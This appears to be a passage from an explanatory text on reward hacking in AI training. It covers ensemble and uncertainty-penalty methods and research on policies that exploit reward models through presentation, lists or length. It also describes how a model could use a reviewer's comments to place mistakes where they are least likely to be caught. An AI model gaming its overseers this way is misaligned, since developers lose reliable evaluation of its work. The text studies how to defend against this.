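Training also changes which outputs the judge sees, so a feature that was real evidence of quality can stop predicting it once training rewards it. Suppose a judge sees 100 neatly presented programs, of which 90 work, and 100 plain ones, of which 60 work. It gives each neat program 0.9 and each plain one 0.6, so its scores are perfectly calibrated. The policy then learns to present every program neatly without changing the code. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90, but still only 150 of the 200 programs work.

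*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that such errors can be arbitrarily large. In its example, a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly chosen treatments, yet the treatment it ranks highest has no benefit. Optimization selects a treatment from a region where the model is wrong, but errors in that region had little effect on the model's average accuracy.

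As with obscure programs, a judge can correct for such changes only if the developer keeps checking new outputs against the truth. A single calibration check before training is weak evidence that the judge's probabilities will still be calibrated by the end.

### Using uncertainty against the policy

In the setups discussed so far, the policy gets more reward by making the overseer more confident. A developer can also give less reward to outputs whose scores are unreliable. The developer needs a second number to do this, because a probability of 0.7 doesn't show how reliable that estimate is. This number often comes from an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same output. The more they disagree, the less the developer trusts their average.

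Suppose five reward models all give program A a probability of 0.70. Four of them give program B 0.65, and the fifth gives it 1.00, perhaps because the policy has found a flaw in that model.

| Way of combining the scores | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The average favors B, while both cautious rules favor A. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) connects such rules by treating the reward r as a distribution instead of a single number. A standard pessimistic formula of this kind is

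−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where E is the average over the distribution and a smaller τ means more caution. A very large τ gives the ordinary average, and a τ near zero gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. With τ = 0.1, program B gets 0.67.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested cautious rules on language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labeled which answers were better. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in random seed. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing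 by the average score eventually made the answers worse, but choosing by the lowest score or by the average minus a variance penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a small penalty for drifting from the original policy eliminated it without noticeably limiting how much the policy improved. To prevent the decline, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly limited improvement.

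### Mistakes that every judge makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In a summarization task, they used a single reward model or an ensemble to select the best of many summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred that summary to one from the original policy. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

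Combining an ensemble's scores cautiously mattered less than having diverse reward models in it. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as subtracting the standard deviation from that average. During reinforcement learning, reward hacking was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles of separately pretrained models, but no ensemble eliminated it.

The remaining failures came from mistakes that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. For example, in one set of human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers contained them. In the summarization task, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training doubled the length of the policy's summaries. Because every reward model gave higher scores to these features, there was little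 disagreement to penalize.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from their training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Coste and colleagues' simulated setup may have had fewer of these shared mistakes because its preferences came from a reward model and its noise came from random flips. If a panel of human reviewers all trusted an assured tone, they would also disagree too little for an uncertainty penalty to have much effect.

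### Discounting doubtful rewards

More recent work combines disagreement among models with disagreement among annotators. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested this on small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, and on simulated walking robots. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal pays 10, and certain trap squares pay 4 although the true objective penalizes them. The method, UARD, scores an action as

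μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)].

Here μ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, σₘ is their standard deviation, and σₕ is the standard deviation of three simulated annotators' ratings. Singha set λ to 2 and both weights to 0.5. With these settings, an action with an estimated value of 4 and both standard deviations equal to 1 would score 1.33.

The next table shows how often the agent visited the trap after training.

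| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting for model disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting for both (UARD) | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty helped little until the measurement affected the agent's choices. On a larger grid, UARD visited traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than a standard deep-learning agent. With a simulated walker, its return stayed near the level associated with stable walking. Other methods reached about three times that return, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator.

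The trap counts make the results look better than they are. In the small grid, UARD's average true return was −4.0. An agent that avoided the trap but never reached the goal would get the same return, losing 0.1 on each of 40 steps. Singha also reports that UARD reduced the gap between observed and true reward from 77.6 to 3.2, but the two average returns listed for UARD, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

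The simulated annotators also made the problem easier. One of them had five times as much random error on trap squares as elsewhere, so disagreement helped identify the squares to avoid. The experiment shows that an agent can use such a warning, but not that real annotators would disagree about the outputs it should avoid. When they disagree about taste, as with the condolence letters, penalizing disagreement would push a policy toward inoffensive letters that perhaps nobody likes much.

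Researchers are now developing similar methods for language models. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. Developers can use these estimates to penalize or filter doubtful outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) selects the answer with the highest lower bound on its reward, calculated by subtracting a penalty that should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. This targets a weakness of ensembles, whose reward models can all give an unusual answer a high score. But an unusually good answer would receive the same penalty.

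*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) avoids the extra computation of an ensemble by training one reward model to give an interval for each answer. It uses held-out data to make the intervals wide enough to contain the right value at a chosen rate. Like the guarantees for chains of judges, this guarantee may weaken as the policy's answers become less like the held-out data.

All of these penalties also reduce what a model gains by being impossible to judge, since obscure programs tend to get uncertain scores. But like a low reward for abstentions, they discourage honest work that is hard to check.

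### Using doubt without showing it

When an overseer is unsure, a developer can lower the reward without telling the model why, so the model has to learn by trial and error. Suppose 20 kinds of change might raise a reviewer's confidence by five points, and only one of them does so without improving the program. By the earlier estimate of 32 outputs with each change and 32 without it, testing all 20 separately would take about 1,300 outputs with graded rewards, compared with about 30,000 with sampled verdicts.

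A model that can read the reviewer's comment about duplicate customers does not need to search this way. If it has learned to pursue high scores, it can tell from the comment where a mistake is least likely to lower its score. The value of showing the reviewer's doubt therefore depends on what the model is already trying to do.

Hiding the doubt also has a drawback, because the reviewer's comment may be the quickest way to find a real bug. A developer can keep much of that benefit by using the doubt to decide what to test. If the reviewer is unsure about duplicate customers, the developer can run tests on duplicates and give the model the results. Those results show whether the code works without revealing what the reviewer would have missed.
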